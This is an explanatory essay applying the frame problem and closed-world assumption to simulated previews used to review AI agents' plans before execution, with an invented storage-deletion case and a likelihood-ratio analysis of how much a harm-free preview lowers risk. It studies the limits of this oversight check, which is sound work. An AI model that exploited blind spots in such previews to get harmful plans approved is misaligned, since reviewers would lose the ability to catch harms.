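# The frame problem and the closed-world assumption in simulated previews of AI plans

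## The frame problem, the closed-world assumption and simulated previews

The frame problem in artificial intelligence is how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. If that list is left out, a program that reasons strictly from the written rules has no grounds for concluding that everything else stayed the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes first posed the problem in 1969, for programs that reason in formal logic. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) describes it as the problem of avoiding having to state every fluent that does not change, where a fluent is a fact that can hold at one time and fail at another. The closed-world assumption, a related convention from database theory, treats as false whatever a record neither contains nor implies.

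Both ideas apply to how people check the plans of AI agents, programs that use a model to choose and carry out actions. Before an agent carries out a plan, a simulator can run it and show a reviewer the predicted result. This simulated run is called a preview, and a preview that shows no harm is a clean preview. The simulator stores certain facts and quantities about the world, called state variables, and can change only those. Anything it does not store is an unrepresented variable and cannot appear in the preview, however badly the plan affects it. A clean preview may therefore mean that the plan is harmless, or that it harms something the simulator does not store.

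### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* introduces the technical problem with two rules about effects:

- Painting: once someone has painted an object a certain colour, the object has that colour.
- Moving: once someone has moved an object to a certain place, the object is in that place.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would say that A is now blue and in the garden, but only the garden follows from the rules. After the painting, the first rule yields "A is blue". Then comes the move, and neither rule says that a thing keeps its colour when it moves. Both rules are true in a world where moving an object turns it green. (The painting step has the same gap, since nothing guarantees that A is still in the house afterwards. The gap does no damage there because the move overwrites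 the position anyway.)

The obvious fix is to add frame axioms, which state that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. This example needs one axiom stating that moving an object preserves its colour and another stating that painting it preserves its position. The expected conclusion then follows. But larger systems need many more axioms. M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, the author has to write almost MN frame axioms. A system with 50 actions and 200 properties, in which each action changes three properties, needs 9,850 frame axioms in addition to its 150 effect rules. For each new property, the author has to go through all 50 actions again.

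Researchers instead want a single default rule, called inertia, under which a fact stays as it was unless something is known to change it. This rule proved surprisingly hard to state in logic because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion, while inertia has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. The encyclopedia's example is moving an object into a pot of paint. A reasoner should normally conclude that a blue object is still blue after being moved, but withdraw that conclusion on learning about the pot. Researchers developed non-monotonic logics to allow this.

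Early attempts selected the course of events with the fewest exceptions to the default. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a turkey. We expect the turkey to die, which is one exception to inertia. But if the gun unloads itself during the wait and the turkey lives, that is also one exception, so counting exceptions gives no reason to prefer the expected outcome. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), attributes the difference to causality, because a shot from a loaded gun explains the death, but nothing explains the unloading.

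The encyclopedia calls the logicians' technical problem "more-or-less solved", and Thielscher could already point to more than one satisfactory solution. Known solutions include Raymond Reiter's successor state axioms, which the next section covers. Programmers had a simpler answer all along, which McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. They alter the parts of the data that represent what changed and leave the rest alone.

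The ramification problem is related to the frame problem and concerns an action's indirect effects, which are changes the action causes although no rule for it mentions them. For example, lifting a cup out of a cupboard also moves the spoon inside the cup.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to work. In the classic example, which Thielscher retells, a car will not start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. A planner has to assume by default that there are no such obstacles, and drop that assumption when there is evidence of one.

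### Knowing that the revision is complete

Philosophers took up the frame problem in the late 1970s and 1980s and turned it into a question about updating beliefs. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could update them when it acts so that they stay roughly true. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate.

Suppose a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its database holds the location of the cup, the room temperature, the position of its arms, the date, the colour of the teapot and many other facts. The robot needs to update the cup's location but not the temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, it needs to update the spoon's location too. Under the sleeping-dog strategy, the robot updates the cup and the cupboard but ignores any spoon, since its goal does not involve one. This saves a lot of computation but leaves the database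 with the wrong location for the spoon.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the remaining question is how the robot could ever determine that it had revised every belief its action affected. It could safely apply inertia to the rest only once it had determined this. Fodor compared the difficulty to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

This is the epistemological frame problem, and solving the logical one does not solve it. In the logical problem, the list of effects is given, and the task is to find a compact way to infer that nothing else changed. The epistemological problem is whether that list is complete. If the robot's rules omit the spoon, even a flawless logic of inertia will validly derive that the spoon is still in the cupboard. Thielscher makes the same distinction when he restricts his work to the narrow technical problems and sets aside the general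 problem of justifying assumptions of persistence.

One reply is that the robot need only consider what is relevant, but relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to register that the cup can now be filled, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because recognising the context requires picking out relevant features, which in turn requires a broader context. Fodor went further and held that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything, with no limit that a designer could set in advance.

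Fodor also attacked the usual defence of inertia, that most things do not change when someone acts. Some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change many things. His deeper objection was that "most things" has no meaning until someone decides what to count. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching the fridge off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a model, but the example shows that inertia is a reasonable assumption only for a sensible choice of properties. Whoever picks a simulator's state variables makes that choice.

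The epistemological problem should trouble an engineer less than Fodor's language suggests, at least inside a narrow domain. The encyclopedia grants that the philosophical objections don't apply to work that aims to produce useful programs rather than reproduce human intelligence. It also records the critics' observation that AI's past successes came in domains like chess, where the possibly relevant facts are fixed and known in advance. Thielscher notes that the early robot Shakey could plan and carry out its plans because it pushed toy blocks around in a closed environment with no unexpected disturbances. A simulator is also a closed environment, but the plan a reviewer approves will run outside it, and the epistemological problem concerns that outside environment.

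### What a missing entry means

The closed-world assumption is a rule for what to conclude about a fact that nobody wrote down, which is a more basic matter than what happens to a fact after an action, the case inertia covers. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defines the assumption formally: if a positive fact cannot be proved from the database, its negation counts as true. Reiter's everyday example is an airline timetable. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the traveller concludes that the flight does not connect them.

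The closed-world assumption saves a lot of writing. Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers and three students, which makes twelve possible pairs, and a table that lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Under the closed-world assumption, the other eight pairs are false without anyone entering them, so the query "who does not teach student B?" returns teachers c and d. Under the open-world assumption, whatever is not stated or derivable is unknown. The same query then returns nobody, because the table doesn't rule out that c or d teaches B.

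Reiter writes that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", which is a strong assumption about the table's author. If the author had not known whether teacher a taught student C, leaving the pair out would have implied that a did not teach C. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, names the rule after this requirement that the listed cases include every case in which the fact is true. Reiter thought most applications warranted the assumption, and that seems right for a timetable that the airline itself maintains.

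The local closed-world assumption falls between the two. It applies the closed-world rule only to the kinds of fact that someone has declared complete and leaves everything else open. AI planners have worked with such declarations. To see how the three assumptions differ, suppose a record contains only the statement that a software service passed its tests. The record has nothing about whether anyone has approved the service for deployment or whether other teams depend on it. Suppose also, for the local reading, that the company has declared its list of approvals complete.

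| Question | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the service pass its tests? | yes | yes | yes |
| Has anyone approved deployment? | no | unknown | no |
| Does another team depend on it? | no | unknown | unknown |

The two "no" answers in the closed-world column have quite different consequences. Treating a missing approval as a refusal is cautious, since the worst result is a delay. Treating a missing dependency as proof that nobody depends on the service is permissive, and someone may switch the service off as a result. Whether the closed-world rule is safe therefore depends on what the record lists. A gap in a list of permissions stops people from acting, but a gap in a list of possible harms can allow a harmful action to go ahead. A preview read as a list of the plan's harms carries this second risk.

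### Kinds of preview

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (Yang, Yang, Wen et al., 2026) gives four reasons why an agent should query a simulated stand-in before it acts on the real environment. Real trials are slow and expensive, some mistakes are hard to undo, the environment reveals an outcome only after the action, and copies of the real environment are scarce. The second reason matters most for plan approval, because an agent on the web may wrongly submit, delete or send something, and nobody can take it back.

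Previews come in several forms. A physics simulator computes how bodies move under forces, and a robotics team may use one to see whether an arm would hit a shelf. A digital twin is a model of one installation, such as a water network or a production line, that its operators keep updated with readings from the installation. In a dry run, a software tool lists the changes it would make to a system without making them. The newest form uses a language model to predict what a command, a click or a tool call (a request that an agent sends to another program) would return. According to Yang and colleagues, such a predictor outputs the state after the operation and the feedback the agent would see, such as printed text, an error message, a test result or a changed page.

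*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators of this last form, which it calls text world models. Each takes a state and a candidate action and returns a textual description of the predicted next state. In some systems the language model makes the prediction itself, and in others it writes a program that makes it. In the simplest use, the simulator predicts the outcome of each proposed action, and the agent goes ahead only if the prediction indicates success.

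The frame problem bears on one design choice in the survey, which is whether a simulator predicts the whole next state or only the change. A web page may run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a typical click alters only a handful of elements, so several developers train their models to predict just the change. DynaWeb predicts a description of the change, then applies it to the old page to construct the new one. Anything the description omits carries over from the old page, so this is a form of the sleeping-dog strategy in which a language model decides what to update.

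Li and colleagues report that language models fine-tuned on recorded interactions predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household, but are markedly less accurate in WebShop, an open-ended mock shop. Errors also accumulate when a simulator predicts many steps in a row. The 99% figure measures agreement with environments whose designers had already fixed everything that could happen in them, so it is weak evidence of how well simulators predict effects outside the represented world. A more relevant 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues, cited in the survey, used language models to simulate organisations' information systems. When only part of a system was visible, the models often failed to predict hidden side effects that cascade through it.

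The limits of a preview are also easier to find in some forms than in others. A dry run works from a definite record, so a reviewer can in principle check what the record covers. A language model writing free text has no fixed list of state variables. It may or may not mention an affected party that no engineer thought to include, so an omission is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues observe that free-form descriptions only weakly constrain consistency and completeness. Yang and colleagues, who call the simulated stand-in a proxy, warn that "treating the proxy as an oracle invites silent failure".

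### The storage example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company rents servers and storage from a cloud provider. The storage comes in volumes, which are virtual disks that servers attach in order to use. The company pays for a volume every month, even if no server has attached it. An AI agent told to cut costs finds 120 unattached volumes and proposes to delete them all. A simulator runs the plan before a reviewer decides whether to approve it.

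The simulator tracks only volumes, servers, the health of services, and cost. For each deletion, it removes the volume from its list and subtracts the monthly charge. It then looks for servers that had the volume attached and finds none, so it leaves every server unchanged. In the simulator, a service's health depends only on the servers it runs on, so every service's health is unchanged too. The preview shows lower cost and no service affected.

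The company also runs a quarterly audit job from a separate account that the simulator does not cover. The job attaches three of the 120 volumes, reads the records on them and detaches them again. For the rest of the quarter, those three look exactly like the other 117. If the plan goes ahead, the records will be missing at the next audit. This is an indirect effect of the kind the ramification problem describes, but the simulator has no state variable to represent it.

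The simulator did not malfunction. It calculated the cost correctly and correctly predicted that no service it tracks would be harmed. A better logic of inertia would have produced the same preview. Nobody would notice the failure until the audit job next ran, perhaps three months after the reviewer approved the plan.

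## Where a simulator assumes that nothing else changes

When a simulator reports that a service is unchanged, it has often only checked the plan for a listed cause of change, found none, and copied the old value forward. The classical solutions to the frame problem derive that something is unchanged in much the same way, and because logicians wrote those solutions out in full, their premise is easy to find. It is a completeness claim, which means that the model is assumed to include every effect of a specified kind within a specified scope.

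### One axiom for each fact

In 1991 Raymond Reiter replaced the mass of frame axioms with one successor state axiom for each fact. The axiom gives the exact conditions under which the fact holds after an action. Take a robot that can pick up, drop and repair things, and the fact that a certain vase is broken. The axiom takes three steps to build:

1. List every way an action can make the fact true. Here there is one: the robot drops the vase and the vase is fragile.
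2. List every way an action can make the fact false. Again there is one: the robot repairs the vase.
3. Assume that both lists are complete. If a whole vase becomes broken, the robot must have dropped it and it must be fragile. If a broken vase becomes whole, the robot must have repaired it.

So the vase is broken after an action if and only if either the robot just dropped it and it is fragile, or it was already broken and the robot did not just repair it.

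For the general form, write F for the fact, T(a) for "action a makes F true in the present situation" and N(a) for "action a makes F false in the present situation". Then for any action the robot is able to perform:

F holds after a ⟺ T(a), or (F held before a, and not N(a))

First suppose the right-hand side is true. If T(a) holds, the effect rule makes F true. If instead F held before and N(a) does not hold, F still holds, because step 3 rules out F going from true to false with nothing on the list to account for it. For the converse, suppose F holds afterwards. If F was false before, T(a) holds by step 3. If F was true before, N(a) cannot hold, because the effect rule would then have made F false.

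The effect rules by themselves cover only actions that change F. Every conclusion that F stayed the same depends on step 3, which is a claim about the world that logic cannot check.

The system described earlier, with 50 actions that each change three of 200 properties, needed 9,850 frame axioms. It now needs 200 successor state axioms. But its 150 effects can involve at most 150 properties, so at least 50 properties have no actions listed as making them true or false. For those, the axiom reduces to "F holds afterwards exactly if it held before", which means that no action can change F. The axiom is the same whether the author checked all 50 actions and found that none affects F, or never thought about F.

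If someone forgets to write a frame axiom, the program fails to prove that a fact persisted, and someone may notice the missing conclusion. But if someone writing successor state axioms forgets an effect, the program wrongly proves that the fact it should have changed persisted.

### Working back from a change to its causes

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, starts from a change and lists the actions that could explain it. He calls such a list an explanation closure axiom and credits the approach to Andrew Haas. Under one of his axioms, if a robot was holding an object and no longer holds it after a single action, that action must have been putting the object down or dropping it. A robot that walks across the room with a box therefore still has the box, because walking is neither of those actions. This conclusion requires only ordinary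 deduction and a complete list of causes, with no default rule.

Closure axioms also work better than frame axioms when several agents act at once. The frame axiom "walking leaves colours unchanged" is false if somebody else can paint the cat while the robot walks. In Schubert's example, a man, a robot and a cat are in a room. The man walks, and the robot carries the cat about in a box. Under a closure axiom, only painting or dyeing can change the cat's colour. Neither the man nor the robot did either, so the cat keeps its colour. To draw this conclusion, the reasoner must know everyone in the room who could act and everything they did.

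A closure axiom can also leave a fact undetermined. Suppose a robot goes to one of two adjacent windows. It may also end up next to the other window, depending on exactly where it stops, which the effect rules don't specify. Under Schubert's axiom, the robot can end up next to a thing only by going to an object that is not remote from that thing. The robot is therefore still not next to a distant door, but the axiom doesn't determine whether it is next to the second window. Schubert's procedure for tracking a plan marks that fact as questionable, and later steps cannot rely on its old value. A planner using the sleeping-dog strategy would have kept the old value and might have built the rest of the plan on it. A preview could also mark the fact as questionable, and a reviewer would learn more from that than from the label "unchanged".

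Schubert acknowledges that his method has limits. In his robot's world, an object changes location only if the robot walks and the object is either the robot itself or something it is carrying. Applied to the world at large, this rule would imply that nothing anywhere moves while the robot picks up a box. Listing more causes doesn't solve the problem. Money can disappear from a pocket through theft as well as spending, but once theft is listed, the plan gives no grounds for ruling it out, because a thief could act while the plan is running.

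He knew of no general way to state which objects and agents a closure axiom should cover, and he thought using probabilities was the most promising approach. A penny on the pavement is much more likely than a dollar bill to still be there the next day. On this view, "unchanged" always means unchanged for some period, and the assumption gets weaker the longer the preview has to hold.

### Why the fewest changes can be the wrong ones

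Preferring the course of events with the fewest changes would make the lists unnecessary, but this fails on the Yale shooting problem because the two possible histories have two changes each. The table shows both histories for a version where firing does not empty the gun.

| | Start | After loading | After waiting | After firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history: gun loaded | no | yes | yes | yes |
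| Expected history: turkey alive | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Odd history: gun loaded | no | yes | no | no |
| Odd history: turkey alive | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A successor state axiom resolves the ambiguity. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when someone fires it, and the turkey dies.

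In an example from Schubert, a robot drops an object that may or may not be fragile. The effect rule is that a fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, and the closure axiom is that an object breaks only if the robot drops it. Together they leave open whether the object broke, which is correct because the reasoner doesn't know whether it was fragile. A method that minimises change predicts that the object is intact and concludes that it was not fragile. Most harms are changes, so a preview that uses such a method will predict no harm whenever it faces this kind of uncertainty.

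An ordinary simulator applies fixed rules to one state to get the next, so it never chooses between whole histories and avoids the Yale shooting problem. The instructions given to a language model can still introduce a preference for little change.

### A simulator limited to its written effects

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether AI agents meet requirements that users leave unstated. A language model simulates the phone on which the agent acts. Each scenario is a text file that lists apps and settings, their current state, the available actions, what each action changes, and rules for side effects. The simulating model is instructed to make changes that are "minimal and realistic" and to apply side effects as the file's rules define them.

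In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones to hear a podcast. According to the file, connecting the earphones also redirects the podcast app's sound, and switching the phone to mono pauses playback. The simulator reproduced both side effects in the published run. The file also contains a traditional frame axiom, which states that changing the mono or balance setting does not change where the sound goes. No rule in the file links the earphones to the volume setting, so the volume stays at 0.55 by default. A phone that stored a separate volume for each headset would behave differently.

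Sirdeshmukh and Wetter explain that, under the same design, the simulator handles a file deletion identically whether or not a backup exists. That suits a test, because a separate scoring rubric checks whether the agent looked for a backup, and a warning from the simulator would prompt it to look. If a company used this simulator for previews, though, the reviewer would see the same result, with no warning, whether the file had three backups or was the only copy.

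Claude Opus 4.5, the model chosen as simulator, scored 98.6% for consistency, which was measured by repeating identical sequences of actions and comparing the resulting states. A side effect missing from the file would be missing from every repetition, so the score is evidence of repeatability but not of completeness.

### Hidden effects and hidden causes

A little notation helps to separate two ways in which an omitted variable can spoil a preview. Let x stand for all the state variables together and a for the action. The simulator computes the next state as

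x′ = f(x, a)

The world also contains u, which is everything the model omits. What really happens depends on both:

x′ = F(x, u, a)
u′ = G(x, u, a)

A hidden effect is a change the plan makes to u, such as the loss of audit records in the storage example. The preview cannot show hidden effects, even if its forecast of x is exactly right.

A hidden cause occurs when u influences x, so that F(x, u, a) differs from f(x, a). The forecast is then wrong even about the variables the simulator does store. Suppose each of the 120 volumes costs $10 a month, and 20 of them are still within the minimum term of the provider's contract. A simulator that stores prices but no contract terms will forecast a saving of $1,200 a month, but the company will save only $1,000 a month until the term ends.

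Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal a hidden cause, as the first invoice after the deletion would here. (A hidden cause is one source of model discrepancy, the systematic gap between a model's output and reality that remains when its inputs and parameters are right.) The same comparison doesn't help find hidden effects, because the forecast has no entry for u to check. A company could run 500 clean-ups and find every cost forecast correct to the cent without learning whether it had destroyed records.

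Over a longer period the two can combine. Suppose a failed audit forces the company to suspend one of its services. Deleting the records changes u immediately, and u changes x at the end of the quarter, when the company fails the audit and suspends the service. The forecast of that service's health, though correct on the day of the deletion, is wrong three months later.

Reiter's axioms can rule out only one of these errors. Reiter claims that they cover everything that can change each fact in the model, so if every successor state axiom for x is true, x has no hidden causes. The plan can still have hidden effects on u, which has no axioms. A reviewer who sees no harm in the preview can conclude that the plan is harmless only by also assuming that the state variables include everything the plan could harm.

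### Whether simulators escape the frame problem

Some philosophers have thought that models avoid the frame problem entirely. Waskan (2003), in *Intrinsic cognitive models*, argues that people predict the consequences of altering things by manipulating the mental equivalent of scale models. He considers this the only known explanation in light of the frame problem. Waskan (2006), in *Models and Cognition*, argues at book length against accounts of thought as inference over sentences, which lack a principled way to determine what needs updating.

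A toy bucket with a blue ball in it shows the attraction. When the bucket moves, the ball moves with it and stays blue, without anyone writing a rule for its position or colour. Waskan writes about the mind, but his notion of a scale model is broad enough to cover simulators. In a later chapter he includes even simple spatial matrices, which are grids of numbers that represent where things are.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning* that the frame problem arises in simulation as much as in systems that reason from stated knowledge. In their example, two stable towers of blocks stand well apart, and someone drops a block on tower A. Any onlooker can see that tower B will be unaffected, but a physics engine, or physics simulator, has to compute the forces on every block of tower B and find that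 they balance at each time step.

This complaint is about unnecessary computation, whereas Waskan's argument is about getting side effects right without a rule for each, so both can be true. The extra computation also has some value for a reviewer, because the engine has checked that tower B stays up under the forces it models, where a rule of inertia would have assumed it. Davis and Marcus mention that a program can sometimes save computation by recognising a repeated situation and retrieving the earlier result. If the program misidentifies the situation, though, it will carry over a result that no longer applies.

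Waskan's argument holds up well for things that are in the model. If a physics engine models a cup with a spoon resting in it, lifting the cup will lift the spoon, although no rule mentions spoons. Logic can do some of this too. In Schubert's example, a robot picks up a blue box with a cup in it and walks away. From a few general axioms about carrying, Schubert proves that the cup has moved, the box is still blue and a doormat elsewhere has not moved. He concedes that his logic is poorly suited to detailed geometry, which is where simulators are strongest.

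The argument is weaker for a computer model than for a physical one. A toy bucket is made of real material, so if there is wet paint inside, the ball will come out painted whether or not the builder thought of paint. In a computer model, the ball's colour is a stored value that no equation of motion changes, so a blue ball stays blue even in a bucket of red paint. Ordinarily, the computer model is right about colour because, as with a frame axiom, somebody decided that moving things doesn't change their colour.

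Davis and Marcus also argue that simulation works best for prediction with complete information and a reasonably good theory, over a moderate range of scales. By complete they mean that, at a chosen level of description, the information includes every relevant entity and every relation that the framework recognises. A person normally decides what is relevant before the simulation starts. Someone simulating the pouring of lemonade at a country fair leaves out the Ferris wheel and the hot-dog vendors by hand, so the simulation cannot show that one of them mattered.

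An ordinary simulator needs a full, definite description of the starting state, so whoever sets it up must also answer questions that nobody has settled. Suppose a video camera sits where the robot starts in Schubert's world. After the robot walks away, the axioms imply neither that the camera moved nor that it stayed, because it might be attached to the robot. The person setting up the simulator has to make the camera either attached or separate, and the preview then shows one outcome as if it were known. Running the simulator both ways would reveal the uncertainty, but only if someone thought to ask whether the camera was attached.

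Simulation also requires idealisation, which means choosing what features of a situation to simplify or ignore. That choice can exclude a harm even when the simulation includes every object. Davis and Marcus describe a physics student who models a pendulum as a point moving on a circle of fixed radius. This is easier than using a full physics engine and quite possibly more accurate, but it assumes that the string stays taut. Real strings can go slack, tangle, knot, get in the way of the bob or snap. The student's simulation cannot show the string breaking, even though it stores the string's length and the bob's position.

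These arguments support a limited form of Waskan's claim. A simulator can produce indirect effects among the variables it represents without anyone writing a rule for each effect, as long as the theory and the idealisation allow them, but it omits any effects on variables it doesn't represent.

### Backed up, and other fridgeons

Whether most things stay the same when someone acts depends on which properties one counts. Fodor showed this by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so that switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Logicians found the example easy to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory can represent the fridge's effect on every particle concisely. It is harder to justify leaving such properties out.

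The encyclopedia compares this to Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which shows that induction, like inertia, depends on the choice of predicates. "Grue" applies before a certain date only to green things and after it only to blue things. Every green emerald examined before the date was also grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue.

According to the philosopher Seager, Patrick Hayes replied to Fodor that AI researchers were looking for a notation, not content. This is a fair reply from someone designing a logic, but it is little help to a reviewer, who has to judge a simulator's content, and in particular whether it includes the properties that matter.

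Properties like Fodor's also occur outside philosophy. A database is backed up if a usable copy of it exists somewhere else. If twelve databases have their only backups on one volume, deleting that volume leaves all twelve without a backup, although nobody has touched the databases themselves. A simulator that stores each database's size, version and response time will correctly show no change in any of these. If it also stored whether each database is backed up, it would have to record twelve losses from the same deletion. Whether something is licensed, insured or within its legal retention period can also change without anyone touching it.

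### Three kinds of "unchanged"

A report that lists a hundred things as unchanged may have reached that word in quite different ways. A reviewer can separate them as follows:

1. Break the summary into single statements, each about one property of one thing at one time. "No service affected" becomes "the payments service is as healthy just after the deletion as it was before", and so on for each service. Include whatever a reader would naturally take the summary to promise.
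2. Look for each property among the simulator's state variables. If it is not there, the property is **absent from the model** and the preview contains no evidence about it.
3. If it is there, find out whether the simulator ran a rule or equation linking this plan's actions to the variable and got the old value back. If so, the "unchanged" is **computed**.
4. If no such rule ran, the simulator copied the old value forward, and the "unchanged" is **carried over by default**.

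A reviewer can usually complete the last two steps by reading the simulator's code or its log of updates. Without access to either, the reviewer can alter the plan so that it should change the variable, then rerun the preview. For example, if the plan deletes a volume attached to a server and the server fails, the simulator has some rule connecting deletions to servers; if the server keeps running, that rule is probably missing. The text files in *Implicit Intelligence* are even easier to check, because a reader can search them for every action that mentions a given setting. Free text from a language model is the hardest to check, because a sentence such as "all other services are unaffected" comes with no rule to inspect. Such a sentence deserves no more trust than a value carried over by default.

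Even when a simulator computes that an object is unchanged, rather than assuming it, the result can be wrong. Davis and Marcus describe someone holding one compact disc in the air and dropping another onto it from a metre above. The falling disc reaches about 4.5 metres per second, so if the simulator's time step is longer than a third of a millisecond, the discs can pass through each other between steps, leaving the lower disc unharmed. They also cite tests of seven physics engines, all of which gave obviously wrong answers to certain simple problems with solid objects.

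When a simulator carries a value over by default, the reviewer should ask Schubert's question: what could change this value, and could any of those things happen during the plan? If there are good reasons to think nothing could change it, the value is supported by an argument and is no longer just a default. If nobody knows, the entry should get Schubert's question mark.

Here is the result for the storage example, assuming that the simulator recalculates a service's health only when one of its servers changes.

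| Statement | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The servers are unchanged | computed | a search of all 120 volumes for attached servers, which found none |
| The services are as healthy as before | carried over by default | no server changed, so the health rule never ran |
| The volumes outside the plan are unchanged | carried over by default | no rule links one volume to another |
| The records for the next audit still exist | absent from the model | nothing: no state variable for what a volume contains |
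| Jobs in other accounts will still run | absent from the model | nothing: the simulator covers one account |

The computed entry is also limited. The search covered only attachments at the moment of the preview, and the audit job attaches its volumes once a quarter, so the search can miss them. An engineer who asked what besides a server could change a service's health might think of jobs that attach volumes on demand, and then of the audit. The two absent entries are in the table only because the reviewer asked what "no service affected" seemed to imply. A more accurate summary would be: "No server has any of these volumes attached now. We assume that the tracked services are therefore unaffected. We have not examined what the volumes contain or who uses them from other accounts."

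## How much a preview without predicted harm lowers the risk

The preview in the storage example contained no evidence about the audit records. Some previews without simulated harm give no evidence that a plan is harmless, but most give some, and a reviewer who ignored them all would throw away useful information. The value of a clean preview depends mainly on how much of the possible harm the simulator represents.

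### Nets, ghosts and picnics

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober has written about when failing to observe something is evidence that it is absent. In one of his examples, which goes back to the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone drags a net through a lake and catches only fish more than ten inches long. The holes in the net are ten inches wide, so smaller fish would have slipped through. The catch is therefore not evidence that the lake has no smaller fish, because it would have looked the same however many there were.

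An observation is evidence against a hypothesis only if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this. For a clean preview it is

P(clean preview | plan harmful) / P(clean preview | plan harmless)

If the ratio is 1, the preview should not change the estimate of the risk. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more the preview should lower that estimate.

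The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have used similar reasoning to study arguments from ignorance, which conclude something because nobody has shown the opposite. Logic textbooks list these as fallacies. Oaksford and Hahn argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004) that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir compare two arguments in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" and "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The second can be a good argument if the drug went through tests that would probably have revealed side effects. On their account, its strength depends on how often the tests detect a real effect, how often they correctly find nothing, and how likely side effects seemed beforehand.

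The reduction in risk also depends on how complete the source is. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that he's coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, he is coming. Between these extremes, your confidence should rise with the number of replies. Making the closed-world assumption means treating every source as complete, as if everyone had replied.

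People seem to respond to the quality of a source when they know it. In one experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21, whereas positive arguments scored only slightly higher than negative ones (4.53 against 4.27). The dialogues were about matters such as privatising public transport, so the results are only indirect evidence about engineers reading previews. They suggest that a reviewer who knew how much a simulator covered would take that into account, but the words "no harm predicted" don't include this information.

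### The likelihood ratio of a clean preview

Three probabilities determine the ratio:

- Coverage, q: the probability that, if the plan is harmful, the simulator represents the route to the harm.
- Detection rate, d: the probability that the preview warns of a harm whose route the simulator represents.
- False-alarm rate, f: the probability that the preview warns although no represented harm is there.

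A harmful plan can get a clean preview in two ways. With probability q, the simulator represents the route to the harm, and the preview then misses it with probability 1 − d. With probability 1 − q, the simulator does not represent the route. It then has no more reason to warn than it would for a harmless plan, so the preview is clean with probability 1 − f. Therefore:

P(clean | harmful) = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)

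P(clean | harmless) = 1 − f

Likelihood ratio = [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)] / (1 − f) = 1 − q(d − f)/(1 − f)

If q = 0, the ratio is 1, and the absence of simulated harm is not evidence that the plan is harmless. The ratio is also 1 if d = f, because the simulator then warns about harmless plans as often as about harmful ones. If q is above zero and d is greater than f, the ratio is below 1, and a clean preview is at least some evidence that the plan is safe.

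At d = 1 the ratio is 1 − q, and making the simulator more accurate about the things it already represents cannot lower it further.

The odds of harm after a clean preview equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. As an example, consider a plan with a 10% chance of being harmful (odds of 1 to 9), with d = 0.95 and f = 0.05. These inputs are illustrative, not measured, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

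| Coverage (q) | Likelihood ratio | Risk after a clean preview | Risk if detection were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

For the third row, suppose there are 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. The simulator represents the route to harm in 70 of the harmful plans. It misses the harm in 5% of those 70, so 3.5 of them get clean previews. So do 28.5 of the other 30 harmful plans and 855 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 887 clean previews, 32, or 3.6%, are for harmful plans.

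In 28.5 of those 32 cases, the simulator did not represent the route to the harm. Perfect detection would therefore remove only about a ninth of the remaining harmful plans. Raising coverage from 0.7 to 0.8 would do more, lowering the risk to 2.6%. At q = 0.95, the remaining harmful plans divide equally between missed detections and missing routes, so improving detection becomes more worthwhile.

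A clean preview also does not lower the risk from harms outside the model. Before the preview, 30 of the 1,000 plans (3.0%) were harmful by a route the model did not represent. Among the 887 plans with clean previews, 28.5 (3.2%) are. The share rises slightly because the preview removed many plans with other problems. So a reviewer who was worried about the audit before seeing the preview should be just as worried afterwards.

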